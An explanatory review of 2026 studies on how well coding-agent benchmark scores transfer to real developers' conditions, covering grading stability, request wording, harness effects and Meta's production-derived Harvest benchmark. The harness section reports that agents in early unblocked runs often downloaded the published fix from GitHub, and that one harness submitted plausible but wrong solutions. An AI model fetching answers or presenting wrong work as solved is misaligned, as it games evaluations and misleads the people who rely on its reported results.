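Ding, Tong and colleagues (*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, 2026) measured how often an unchanged patch gets a different verdict when it is tested again. They took 1,929 stored results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly modifies its own coding agent and tests the new versions on SWE-bench Verified. Each result was one agent version's patch for one task. They ran the tests three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor.

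| Comparison | Verdicts that changed, of 1,929 |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs with four processors | 2 |
| Four processors against a quarter of one | 2 |
| Original record against the new runs | 23 |
| First machine against a second machine, four processors | 10 |
| Old container images against rebuilt ones | 16 |

No row exceeds 1.2%. The best agent version stayed the best, and the system's three variants kept their order. But the best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change to reverse their order. The study can't show that a lead of one or two tasks would hold.

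The 23 differences from the original record show that results can change with the environment even when the patch stays the same. Seven followed a change to the list of required tests. Nine involved tests that need to fetch a web page, but Ding and colleagues had switched off the network for the new runs. The other seven came from one Django task. Those patches passed in all 42 runs on the first machine and in none of the 42 runs on the second, where the logs contain database errors. Ding and colleagues didn't find the cause.

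Limiting the tests to a quarter of a processor changed almost no verdicts because they had plenty of time to finish. The same limit might still hurt an agent repairing code, since every build and test run would take longer and leave less time for the repair.

These verdicts were stable between Linux containers, but that doesn't guarantee they would hold on another operating system. In OS-Bench, fewer than half of the GPT-5.6-Sol patches that passed on Linux also passed on Windows. Those tasks were about platform differences, so ordinary bug fixes would probably pass on Windows more often.

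### Correct patches that need a different package

Ding and colleagues also tested whether patches that SWE-bench Pro had accepted would be rejected with the network switched off during grading. None of the 281 patches they could evaluate was rejected. However, the setting made a difference only for Go projects, which may download packages during a test run, and only 59 of the patches were for Go. If the patches are independent of each other, zero rejections out of 59 is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 5%.

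Some graders use a stricter setup that can reject correct work. They run offline with a stored set of packages, chosen to fit the reference solution (the change that the project's developers made). Ding and colleagues tested this on 11 Go tasks whose reference solution changes a package. With the stored packages, the reference solution passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 model-written patches failed, though the benchmark had accepted all 15. On one task, three models had each added a version of a package that the reference solution didn't use, so the tests failed offline. All six patches passed once the grader had the packages they needed.

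The researchers chose tasks where this problem was likely, so the 6 out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often it happens. The result does show that checking a grader with only the reference solution can miss the problem.

The same rejection might be right in a company, because the patch won't build there if the company's private package store lacks the version the agent chose. A benchmark that rejects the patch would therefore understate the agent's success for most developers, but accepting the patch would overstate it for such a company.

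### Speed improvements on four types of machine

Verdicts are much less stable when the task is to make code faster. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the reference patches for 740 tasks from three performance-optimization benchmarks on four types of Google Cloud machine. Two types had Intel processors and two had AMD, and Google released them between 2019 and 2025. All had the same number of virtual processors and the same amount of memory. Each patch ran in three rounds on each machine, or 12 times in total.

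| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the old code all 12 times | Met the benchmark's own rule all 12 times | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf's running times varied less between runs than those of the other two benchmarks, but the variation of about 1.4 percentage points was still far larger than its typical improvement of 0.03%. GSO's improvements are large, but its rule generally requires a speed-up of at least 1.2 times on every selected test. Most of its reference patches made the code faster on every machine, but they often fell short of the required speed-up on at least one test.

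Passing all 12 runs is a demanding standard. If the runs were independent, a patch with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. The share of tasks valid in any single run is therefore higher than the reported figures suggest.

Chen and colleagues didn't run the agents' patches on all four machines, so they didn't measure whether the ranking of agents would change. SWE-fficiency's scoring rule gives some reason to expect that it could. The rule divides each patch's speed-up by that of the reference patch and takes the harmonic mean, which gives enormous weight to very low values:

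```
score = number of tasks / Σ (1 / relative speed-up)
```

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.225 over 498 tasks. On one task its relative speed-up was 0.00134. The inverse of that figure, about 746, made up about a third of the 2,213 or so by which the number of tasks is divided to give the score. If the patch had matched the reference on that task, the score would have been about 0.34. Under this scoring rule, a change in one verdict can matter more than a broad improvement across many tasks. On a benchmark that counts solved tasks, one changed verdict would move the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

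### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, although the tasks had passed human review and automated checks before release. They had AI agents collect user complaints and records of earlier runs, label possible defects and propose repairs. A program then checked whether each reference solution still passed, and the maintainers decided what to change.

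In 16 tasks, the tests didn't match the instructions. One test, for example, required the agent to leave a database file identical to the last byte, which the instructions never mentioned. Twelve tasks had drifted because package versions, web pages or online services had changed since release. Eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. (Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.)

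Scores rose by up to 12 points after the repairs, which became Terminal-Bench 2.1. On one task, the average success rate across agents went from 5% to 80%. The repairs also corrected some undeserved passes. On another task, a broken build had left the grader without a correct answer to compare with, and fixing it lowered the rate from 53% to 37%.

A 12-point rise is nearly as large as the 13-point gap between GPT-5.5's scores on the Linux and Windows benchmarks. A company that compares its own trial with an old Terminal-Bench 2.0 score could easily mistake a benchmark defect for an effect of its environment. Adding a fixed number of points to the old score wouldn't correct for this, because the two weakest of the 19 agents lost accuracy after the repairs.

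The ranking changed much less. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was 0.958. No agent moved more than three places. For 19 agents without ties, the formula is:

```
ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ(change in rank)² / (19 × (19² − 1))
```

A correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, as they would if 12 of the 19 agents each moved two places. The correlation is high because strong agents stayed well ahead of weak ones, but it still allows many changes in order among closely ranked agents, which are the ones a buyer usually chooses between.

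Many of those close rankings weren't reliable in the first place. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, an analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 on the forum LessWrong, found that the scores of 24 of 25 pairs of adjacent agents differed by no more than chance could explain. Five points separated fifth place from thirteenth.

### Why a stable ranking after repairs may not hold on developers' machines

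A ranking that survives repairs to nearly a third of the tasks may not survive a move to developers' machines. The repairs left 61 tasks unchanged, so more than two-thirds of each score still comes from the same tasks, whereas a move from a Linux container to a Windows laptop behind a proxy could affect every task.

The repairs also mostly fixed errors that affected many agents. Five tasks, whose old tests had often rejected valid solutions, accounted for about 63% of the total change in success rates on the repaired tasks. Correcting such a test tends to help every agent that could already do the task, whereas the files added in DuMateBench hurt some agents much more than others.

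An environment problem can be specific to one agent. In an earlier set of repairs, the Chinese AI company Z.ai changed the containers to work with Claude Code, according to Buchanan and colleagues. For example, it installed a small package of system utilities because Claude Code crashed without it. Z.ai reported that the environment changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. An agent that didn't need those utilities would have gained nothing from their installation. Terminal-Bench 2.1 left out changes made for a particular harness, so its stable ranking provides little evidence about such problems.

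Finally, the repairs made the environments more predictable. Maintainers pinned package versions, removed some links to outside services, and gave the reference solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needed. These repairs are sensible for a benchmark, because its results should be repeatable over time. But developers work with packages that change, services that go down and laptops that run out of memory, and a ranking that stayed the same after the repairs may still change under those conditions.

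Testing whether benchmark results transfer to developers' machines would require running the same agents on the same tasks there. A company could begin more cheaply by grading existing patches from several agents on its own build server. If one agent's patches fail much more often there than on the benchmark, the company has found a difference without paying for new runs. If every agent's patches pass as they did on the benchmark, the company still needs to check how the agents work on its laptops, but it can then attribute any drop in the solve rate to the agents' work rather than the grading.

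## Experiments with realistic requests and different harnesses

A company could copy a benchmark's container exactly and still see different solve rates, because its developers write their own requests and choose their own harness. In the theory of external validity, the request is part of the task and the harness is part of the agent, so a result may not hold if either changes. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), an opinion piece without data, points out that most benchmark harnesses are minimal, while a developer's harness may load instruction files, documentation tools and a dozen extensions.

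Requests and harnesses are easier to study than the operating system because researchers can rewrite a request, or run the same model in a second harness, without changing the repository or hidden tests. If the solve rate then changes by more than it usually does between runs, the new request or harness is the cause.

### What developers leave out of a request

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the problem statements in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 718 opening requests from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents. It sorted the content of each bug report into five parts. The table shows these parts in an invented issue about the leap-day bug, next to a short request made from it. The last two columns give the share of real bug reports that contain each part.

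| Part | Formal issue | Short request | Benchmarks | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | `parse_date` raises an error for 29 February 2028 | "parse_date crashes on 29 feb, fix it" | 100% | 99.8% |
| Desired behaviour | Return the date in leap years, reject it in others | – | 73.5% | 5.4% |
| Steps to reproduce | Call `parse_date("2028-02-29")` | – | 66.9% | 8.9% |
| Environment | Python 3.12 on Ubuntu | – | 25.9% | 3.3% |
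| Additional information | Link to an earlier discussion | – | 47.8% | 26.9% |

Across bug reports and feature requests, 88% of developers' requests contained only the problem, or the problem and some additional information, compared with 7% of benchmark tasks. The difference in length is smaller, presumably because some developers paste in long error messages. Developers' requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 on four benchmarks.

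The 718 requests also leave out some very detailed ones. Kim and colleagues began with 1,589 requests and removed 523 (about a third) that were plans written by Claude Code in its planning mode. Removing them makes sense in a study of how people write, but such plans give an agent plenty of detail, so the 88% overstates how sparse agents' real inputs are.

### How much short requests lower the solve rate

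Kim and colleagues turned formal issues into short requests in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4 divided each problem statement into its parts without rewriting it.
2. The researchers kept tasks that had every part. (For 101 bugs that lacked only the environment, they took it from the container.) After quality checks, 381 tasks remained.
3. GPT-5.4 rewrote the text as casual instructions, leaving code and error messages unchanged.
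4. The agent received only the problem, or the problem and additional information, in about the proportions found in SWE-chat.

Seven models attempted both versions three times in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness whose only tool is Bash.

| Model | Original issue | Short request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
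| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

All seven models scored lower with short requests, by 6.4 points on average. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on new features. None of the seven was among the strongest models available at the time, and the drop for those could be larger or smaller.

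The evidence that rankings change is weaker. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but second and fourth place had been only one point apart. Kim and colleagues report that its gain relative to Qwen3.7 Plus was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but seven models make 21 pairs, and one pair could easily show a shift this large by chance. The top model and the bottom three kept their places.

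### Which missing information matters

*Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier experiment by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also rewrote formal issues using patterns from developers' real interactions. According to Kim and colleagues, its rewrites changed several properties of a request at once, making it hard to tell which change affected the agents. To avoid this problem in RealSWE, Kim and colleagues removed one part at a time in tests with four of the models.

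Casual wording alone made no consistent difference. For bugs, removing the additional information, environment and steps to reproduce lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Then removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points. For new features, leaving out the reason for the request lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was clear for only one of the four models.

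Whether the request states the desired behaviour is therefore an effect modifier and can be included in the transport formula. In the benchmarks, 73.5% of bug reports state it, compared with 5.4% of developers' requests. If stating it raises the solve rate by 8.0 points for every bug, moving from the benchmarks' share to the developers' share lowers the solve rate by 0.681 × 8.0, or about 5.4 points. RealSWE's drop for bugs is much larger, at 9.1 points, mainly because RealSWE kept only tasks whose original issue had every part. The adjustment to an ordinary SWE-bench score should therefore probably be smaller than RealSWE's drop.

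Keeping the hidden tests fixed can also penalise sensible repairs. Tasks in SWE-bench Pro come with a list of requirements that the tests check, and Kim and colleagues merged this list into the issue before dividing it up. When the desired behaviour is removed from the issue, an agent has to guess it, and a sensible guess can fail the tests. For example, if a user enters 29 February in a non-leap year, one repair might return 1 March and another a clear error message. A developer might accept either, but only one would pass the tests. Some of the drop in the solve rate therefore comes from agents guessing differently from the original contributor, but how much can't be determined from the solve rate.

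### Would the developer answer if the agent asked?

The drop in performance on RealSWE may overstate the loss in real use, because its agents can't ask questions. The developer who reports the leap-day crash, for example, knows what should happen instead and could tell an agent that asked.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents handle shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified. Agents received the full issue, a shortened issue, or a shortened issue and the chance to question a simulated user who had the full one. One shortened issue described a method that fails on byte input but left out the method's name. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method it was, and the simulated user replied that it was `Header.fromstring`. When they could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many shortened issues as full ones, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many.

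These results support the objection, but only for agents that ask questions, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues had instructed the agents to ask. When the instructions only told agents to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the shortened issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when told that its success depended on asking. Those models are old now, but *CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask still often miss necessary questions.

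The shortened issues were also vaguer than most real requests. Ambig-SWE prompted GPT-4o to make them too abstract for an agent to solve, and real vague issues contained more code and error messages. The results are therefore better for showing that answering an agent's questions helps than for estimating how much developers lose by writing short requests.

A conversation can also make a task harder. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) adapted 75 tasks from three benchmarks. Its main simulated user begins with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and reveals the remaining requirements a few at a time, much like the demanding senior developers in SWE-chat. A second, more cooperative simulated user explains the requirements when asked. The final tests are the same in every case.

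| Model | Full request at the start | Requirements revealed gradually | Cooperative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 25.3% |

Even with the cooperative user, the two best models scored about 20 points lower than they did with a full request. When Raghavendra and colleagues examined 287 failed runs, the most common problems were technical mistakes and requirements that the agent was given earlier but never implemented. About 12% of the problems were requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, so the drop is partly due to the simulation. The researchers also picked tasks with many layered requirements, which suit this kind of conversation but probably make it harder than one about a typical bug fix.

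The objection is therefore right when the missing fact fits in one answer and the agent asks for it. It doesn't hold for long tasks whose requirements arrive in pieces, where agents may lose more than the 6.4 points they lose in RealSWE. Developers can also usually send a correction if the first patch is wrong, so many of RealSWE's failures would lead to one more message rather than a failed task.

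Which agent is best may also depend on how well each one works through a conversation. King and Flanigan (2026) found in *Dialogue-SWEBench* that better coding models weren't always better at solving tasks through dialogue. In SWE-INTERACT, when the user revealed requirements gradually, the top two models stayed on top, but their lead over Sonnet 4.6 shrank from more than 26 points to eight or less.

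### Whether harnesses matter less as models improve

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories (step-by-step records of runs) from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined eight harnesses with 14 models, and almost all attempted all 500 tasks. The paper estimated the effect of the harness by comparing agents that shared a model, and the effect of the model by comparing agents that shared a harness.

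Changing the model had the larger effect, with a range of 51.5 points among six models in SWE-agent. But those models run from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4 Sonnet, and a buyer would normally choose between current models that are much closer together. The effect of the harness appeared to shrink over three generations of Claude:

| Model | Solve rates | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent 33.6%, OpenHands 53.0% | 19.4 |
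| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent 66.6%, OpenHands 70.4%, EPAM-AI 76.8% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands 78.3%, Sonar 79.2% | 0.9 |

The trend is less clear than it looks in the last column. The 3.8-point gap excludes EPAM-AI, which used the same model, and including it raises the gap to 10.2 points. The 0.9-point gap is between a different pair of harnesses. Only the 19.4-point and 3.8-point gaps compare the same two harnesses, and teams submitted those results at different times, so SWE-agent itself may have improved. Each agent also ran only once.

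Agreement on individual tasks is better evidence. The two agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same result on 71% of tasks, and the two with Claude Opus 4.5 on 93%. Agents that solve most tasks agree more often by chance, which explains some of this increase. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, also rises from about 0.43 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. With the stronger model, the choice between these harnesses had less effect on which tasks the agent solved.

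In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran a controlled comparison of Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode using seven models. They reran many of the combinations unchanged to measure chance variation. They also blocked internet access, because in early runs without the block, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Harness comparisons that allow web access may partly measure how easily each agent finds the fix online.

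On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered 13% of results, the same share that changed when the same harness was run again. Changing the model altered 26%. No harness was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest model in all three harnesses. With that model, Claude Code scored about two points higher than the other two harnesses on 391 easier tasks, but the difference could be chance.

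### When the harness still makes a large difference

The trend in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study comes only from SWE-bench Verified, so it may not hold for other kinds of work. Cross-system migration may be an exception, because some models' scores on the Linux tasks in OS-Bench differed widely between harnesses. Chance may explain some of this difference.

Models may depend less on the harness in SWE-bench Verified because they have probably seen much of the code in its 12 popular public repositories during training. Migration tasks also involve more files, which gives a harness more chances to lose track of something. No experiment has tested either explanation.

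Some large differences between harnesses appear when an agent reaches a limit on response length or context. In Liu and Han's study, Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate was eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses. OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a response reaches its maximum length, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a context window of about 20,000 tokens. The model completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43, when the harness shortened old tool results and intervened in stalled work. Developers who run small models on their own computers may face a similar limit, so harness comparisons that use a large context window might not transfer to them.

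Other large gaps may come from the way researchers connect a harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the scores of five harnesses using the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. One of these harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A developer who installs the finished product wouldn't be limited by a minimal connection.

Even a small average difference between harnesses can matter to a buyer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32% of the variance in results to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness. If about half of all attempts succeed, those last two shares correspond to standard deviations of about eight points between models and 2.7 points between harnesses. Many leaderboard leads are smaller than 2.7 points. The benchmark also lost 13 attempts because two harnesses used a different version of Node,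 which runs JavaScript, than the grader did. The agent rebuilt a component for the harness's version, which crashed the grader.

### Differences in cost and kinds of failure

Harnesses with similar solve rates can differ greatly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in solved tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost difference was 8%. Harnesses that tie on a benchmark with no spending limit could therefore have different solve rates at a company that limits spending per task.

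Vats and Golev (2026) report a much larger difference in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, where OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose. Differences in how tokens were counted probably explain much of this gap. Goose's total averages under 800 tokens per turn with one of the models, which is about what the fixed instructions alone take in the lightest harness Liu and Han tested.

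Vats and Golev's more useful result is that agents failed in different ways depending on the harness. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, and solve rates with the same model differed by at most eight points. With both models, OpenHands sometimes submitted a plausible but wrong solution, a failure they never recorded for Goose or OpenCode. OpenCode often ran out of time, partly because it had no limit on the number of turns. An engineer who studied failures in OpenCode would try to make the agent faster, but developers using OpenHands would need it to check its work better.

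## Benchmarks built from recorded developer work

A production-derived benchmark takes its tasks from the records of a company that already uses a coding agent. Those records contain the requests developers typed and the code they accepted, so building the benchmark takes less guessing about developers' conditions than rewriting requests or swapping harnesses does. The benchmark's codebase, languages and requests come from the target setting, but it covers only the work that somebody can turn into a graded task.

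### How Meta turns a session into a task

Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe how Meta does this. REAP is the pipeline, and Harvest is the benchmark it produced. Meta's coding assistant logs when a developer accepts its code and keeps it in a change that lands, meaning that the change passes review and joins the company's codebase. The log links each landed change to the conversation behind it. REAP then works as follows:

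1. Keep the developer's message word for word. Harvest uses only conversations in which the developer sent a single message, and REAP drops any change that came out of several conversations.
2. Filter the messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorts them into 17 types of task, and REAP drops the types that tests can't grade, such as requests for an explanation. It also drops automatic template messages and any message that names the landed change by its number, because an agent could look that change up.
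3. Back the change out. REAP reverses the landed change in today's codebase and leaves everything else alone. If later edits conflict with the reversal, it drops the task.
4. Select tests. A service in Meta's build system predicts which tests the change is likely to affect. REAP takes those that passed when they last ran on the current code.
5. Check relevance. An AI agent reads the change and the source of each test, and keeps the tests that depend on the changed code. A similar name isn't enough.
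6. Run each remaining test three times without the change. The first two runs are a warm-up, because new test machines often fail to start properly. The test counts as fail-to-pass if the third run fails and its log shows no known infrastructure error.

The agent under evaluation then receives only the developer's message, and the tests grade its patch.

Jha and colleagues originally ran the tests once and then checked which were relevant. Some unrelated tests failed because of crashes and timeouts and so looked like fail-to-pass tests, which meant an agent could later pass the task with an empty patch. When the researchers checked relevance first, they had few enough tests to run each one repeatedly, and they ended up with 132 tasks instead of 108.

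The AI filters make mistakes too. Two of the researchers checked 100 decisions about whether tests could grade a request and 50 about whether a test was relevant. The filters matched their agreed answers 87% and 86% of the time. Before discussion, the two people had agreed with each other 85% and 70% of the time. Because the questions were yes-or-no, one of them must have matched the final answer whenever they disagreed, so on average each person matched it about 92% and 85% of the time. The relevance filter was therefore as good as a person, and the request filter was slightly worse. The paper concludes that the filters are about as reliable as people, or more so, because it compares their accuracy with how often the two people agreed, which understates each person's accuracy. Ten of the request filter's 13 errors discarded usable tasks, which makes the benchmark smaller but doesn't corrupt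 its scores.

### Why Meta can't restore an old version of its codebase

To recreate the leap-day bug in the date library, a benchmark builder can take the old snapshot and seal it in a container. Meta keeps its code in a monorepo, a single very large repository that many teams share, and the tools around it move along with the code:

- Services for searching and navigating the code index the latest version and keep little history.
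- Compilers and command-line tools expire, for example after 30 to 365 days.
- Build systems and type checkers often rely on precomputed indexes of the whole repository, which expire within days or weeks. Today's tools may be unable to rebuild them for old code.
- Company policy may forbid running outdated code against services close to production.

Someone could still retrieve last year's files, but an agent might be unable to search, build or test them.

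Backing out a single change keeps the tools working but creates an environment that never existed. The rest of the code is newer than the developer's request, so it may contain examples or documentation that weren't there at the time. The environment also lacks any unfinished edits the developer had on their machine. Jha and colleagues hope to record these edits in future.

As other people edit the same files, Meta can no longer cleanly undo more and more of the old changes that Harvest's tasks are built on, so it has to keep rebuilding the benchmark from recent sessions. Because the sessions are recent, models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Models tested on the same version of Harvest can still be compared, but a score can rise from one version to the next simply because the tasks changed.

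### Five models on Harvest and SWE-bench Pro

Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each on the 132 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 58.2%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about one percentage point of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind, and the lowest score was 42.9%.

One percentage point on Harvest is little more than one of its 132 tasks. Repeated runs show how much a score varies on these tasks, but not how much it would change with a different 132 tasks from the same company. At a solve rate of 58%, the choice of tasks alone makes the result uncertain by about eight points either way, which is too much to rank the top three.

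All five models also appear on Scale's public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | About 57–58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | About 57–58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | Clearly below the top three |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% | Clearly below the top three |

The same three models score higher than the same two, so the ranking roughly carries over, but the 13-point spread among the top three does not. The top three also used tools differently to reach similar scores on Harvest. Gemini 3.1 Pro used shell commands for 56% of its tool calls, while GPT-5.4 relied more on search. A company that restricts shell commands might therefore find a difference in performance between these two models that Meta didn't.

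Subtracting one column from the other does not give a reliable transfer gap, because the result depends on the model and on the benchmark used for comparison. By this measure, GPT-5.4 would lose one or two points by moving to Meta's codebase, while Claude Opus 4.6 would gain six and Gemini 3.1 Pro would gain 11 or 12. A comparison with SWE-bench Verified would suggest a loss of about 20 points, since the older Claude Opus 4.5 already solved 78% of its tasks.

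None of these figures measures the effect of Meta's environment, because nearly everything else differs between the benchmarks too. Hack, a language developed at Meta, is the most common language in Harvest, and SWE-bench Pro has no Hack tasks. Refactoring and new features are the most common types of work in Harvest, with fewer bug fixes. Its requests are developers' own messages, which may mention internal tools without explaining them, whereas SWE-bench Pro supplies a list of requirements. The typical Harvest task has only one fail-to-pass test. The harnesses also differ. To estimate a transfer gap, researchers would have to hold most of these factors fixed, for example by giving agents the same Harvest tasks with and without Meta's internal tools.

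Meta can use the Harvest results directly to choose a model, so it doesn't need to know the transfer gap. A company without such a benchmark would need the gap to judge how much to discount a public score, but it can't get the gap from Harvest.

### Context files help one harness and not another

Harvest is more informative when only one thing changes. Jha and colleagues tested context files, their name for the instruction files that developers write for agents.

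With a basic harness, the files raised the solve rate by 6.4 points, or about eight tasks. They pointed the agent to specialised tools, such as a test runner for the relevant part of the code, and reduced the number of sessions that ran out of steps from seven to four, but runs took about 32% longer. With a richer harness that had roughly three times as many tools, the files did not help and may have done slight harm. Jha and colleagues think the richer harness's navigation and diagnosis tools already provided what the files described.

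A company with good context files therefore can't add six points to a benchmark score without knowing which harness produced it. The effect might also differ for files with other contents. An agent can't use a search tool to find an unwritten agreement to leave a certain module alone, so a context file that mentions the agreement could help in any harness. But Harvest's tests might not detect a violation of the agreement, and then the solve rate wouldn't reflect the benefit.

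### What drops out before a request becomes a task

REAP started with tens of thousands of landed changes and ended with 132 tasks, less than 1% of the starting number. Much of the developers' work was already excluded because it never led to a landed change.

| Missing from Harvest | Reason |
|---|---|
| Conversations with several messages from the developer | Harvest covers only single-message conversations |
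| Explanations, documentation, changes to appearance only | Tests can't grade them |
| Requests that never led to a landed change | There is no accepted change to supply the tests |
| Changes to code that others have since reworked | They no longer back out cleanly |
| Many removals of unused code | Removing code rarely makes a failing test pass |

Jha and colleagues expect the remaining tasks to be cleaner and better specified than Meta's requests in general. Excluding multi-message conversations probably removes many requests where the first attempt failed, and excluding code that others soon rework presumably removes work on the fastest-changing parts of projects.

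The need for a landed change may do the most damage, because whether a change lands depends partly on the agent that the developer was using. Suppose developers make 600 easy requests and 400 hard ones. The current agent's work lands for 80% of the easy requests and 20% of the hard ones, so the benchmark contains 480 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. The company then tests two new agents, F and G:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Benchmark | All requests |
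|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent F | 75% | 25% | 67.9% | 55% |
| Agent G | 70% | 45% | 66.4% | 60% |

The benchmark overstates both agents' solve rates and ranks the wrong agent first. G's advantage is on hard requests, and most of those are missing from the benchmark because the old agent couldn't handle them. Reweighting the requests by difficulty would correct this if someone had recorded which ones were hard and if the few hard requests that remain were typical of the missing ones. The second condition is doubtful because the remaining hard requests are those the old agent could solve.

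However, developers may have edited the old agent's code before an accepted change landed, and their help would have kept some hard requests in the benchmark. This may partly explain why the best model solved only 58% of the tasks, even though all of them had ended in an accepted change. Another possible reason is that the tests reject some reasonable alternatives to the change that landed.

### What developers ask for in JetBrains sessions

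Session records can also describe work that never becomes a graded task. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) analysed 4,782 sessions from developers using an agent inside JetBrains' programming tools, looking only at the users' roughly 14,000 messages.

About half of the sessions (50.9%) contained a single message, 33% contained at least three, and one in ten contained eight or more. Sessions with three or more messages accounted for roughly 70% of all messages, and single-message sessions for only about 17%. If Meta's developers behave similarly, Harvest's restriction to single-message conversations leaves out about half of their sessions and most of their messages.

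A language model sorted the messages into 16 types. Bug fixes made up 25.9% and new features 18.9%, for a total of 44.8%, compared with 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Developers also asked the agent to plan, review, refactor and run things. In the longer sessions, 6.1% of messages were questions about how the project's code worked and 9.7% were general programming questions. These shares are approximate, because when three models classified the same 100 sessions, the labels from any two of them matched about 76% of the time, and nobody has checked the labels against human ones.

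Slinko and colleagues compared JetBrains's longer sessions with those in three public collections. They looked at each collection's "task flow", which is its mix of session lengths, message types and transitions from one type to the next. SpecStory was the most similar but had more planning. Short commands and requests to run something dominated DataClaw, while running and planning dominated SWE-chat. The share of sessions with at least three messages also varied, from 52% in SpecStory to 70% in SWE-chat. People who publish their sessions may differ from ordinary users, and the products differ too. So RealSWE's shortened requests match SWE-chat but may not match what JetBrains users type.

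### Splitting benchmark requests to resemble real sessions

Slinko and colleagues conclude that no benchmark is realistic for everyone, and that benchmark builders should measure a specific group of users and make the benchmark's conversations match that group's. They keep the repositories and tests from SWE-bench Pro and change only the messages. A language model splits each request into three parts without adding or dropping any requirements. For the leap-day bug, the first message might ask the agent to stop the crash, the second to reject 29 February in other years, and the third to preserve time zones. They also add questions about how the code works to some tasks, with hidden reference answers.

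An alignment score measures how closely the result matches the target:

```
S = 1 − JSD(target, benchmark)
alignment score = 100 × (S for lengths × S for types × S for transitions)^(1/3)
```

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The original requests score 0 for similarity to JetBrains's longer sessions because each is a single message. Splitting them raises the score to 59.6. Adding questions, with the number and placement also chosen, raises it to 77.8.

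The score covers only the conversation. A benchmark could score 100 and still use the wrong operating system, codebase or level of difficulty. No one has tested whether benchmarks with higher scores predict developers' results better. Planning and code review are still missing because it isn't clear how to grade them automatically.

In a pilot, Slinko and colleagues ran four models three times on 700 tasks, giving them the request both all at once and in three parts. Splitting the request roughly doubled the cost per task. The solve rate rose for some models and fell for others, but most of these changes were no larger than the variation between identical runs.

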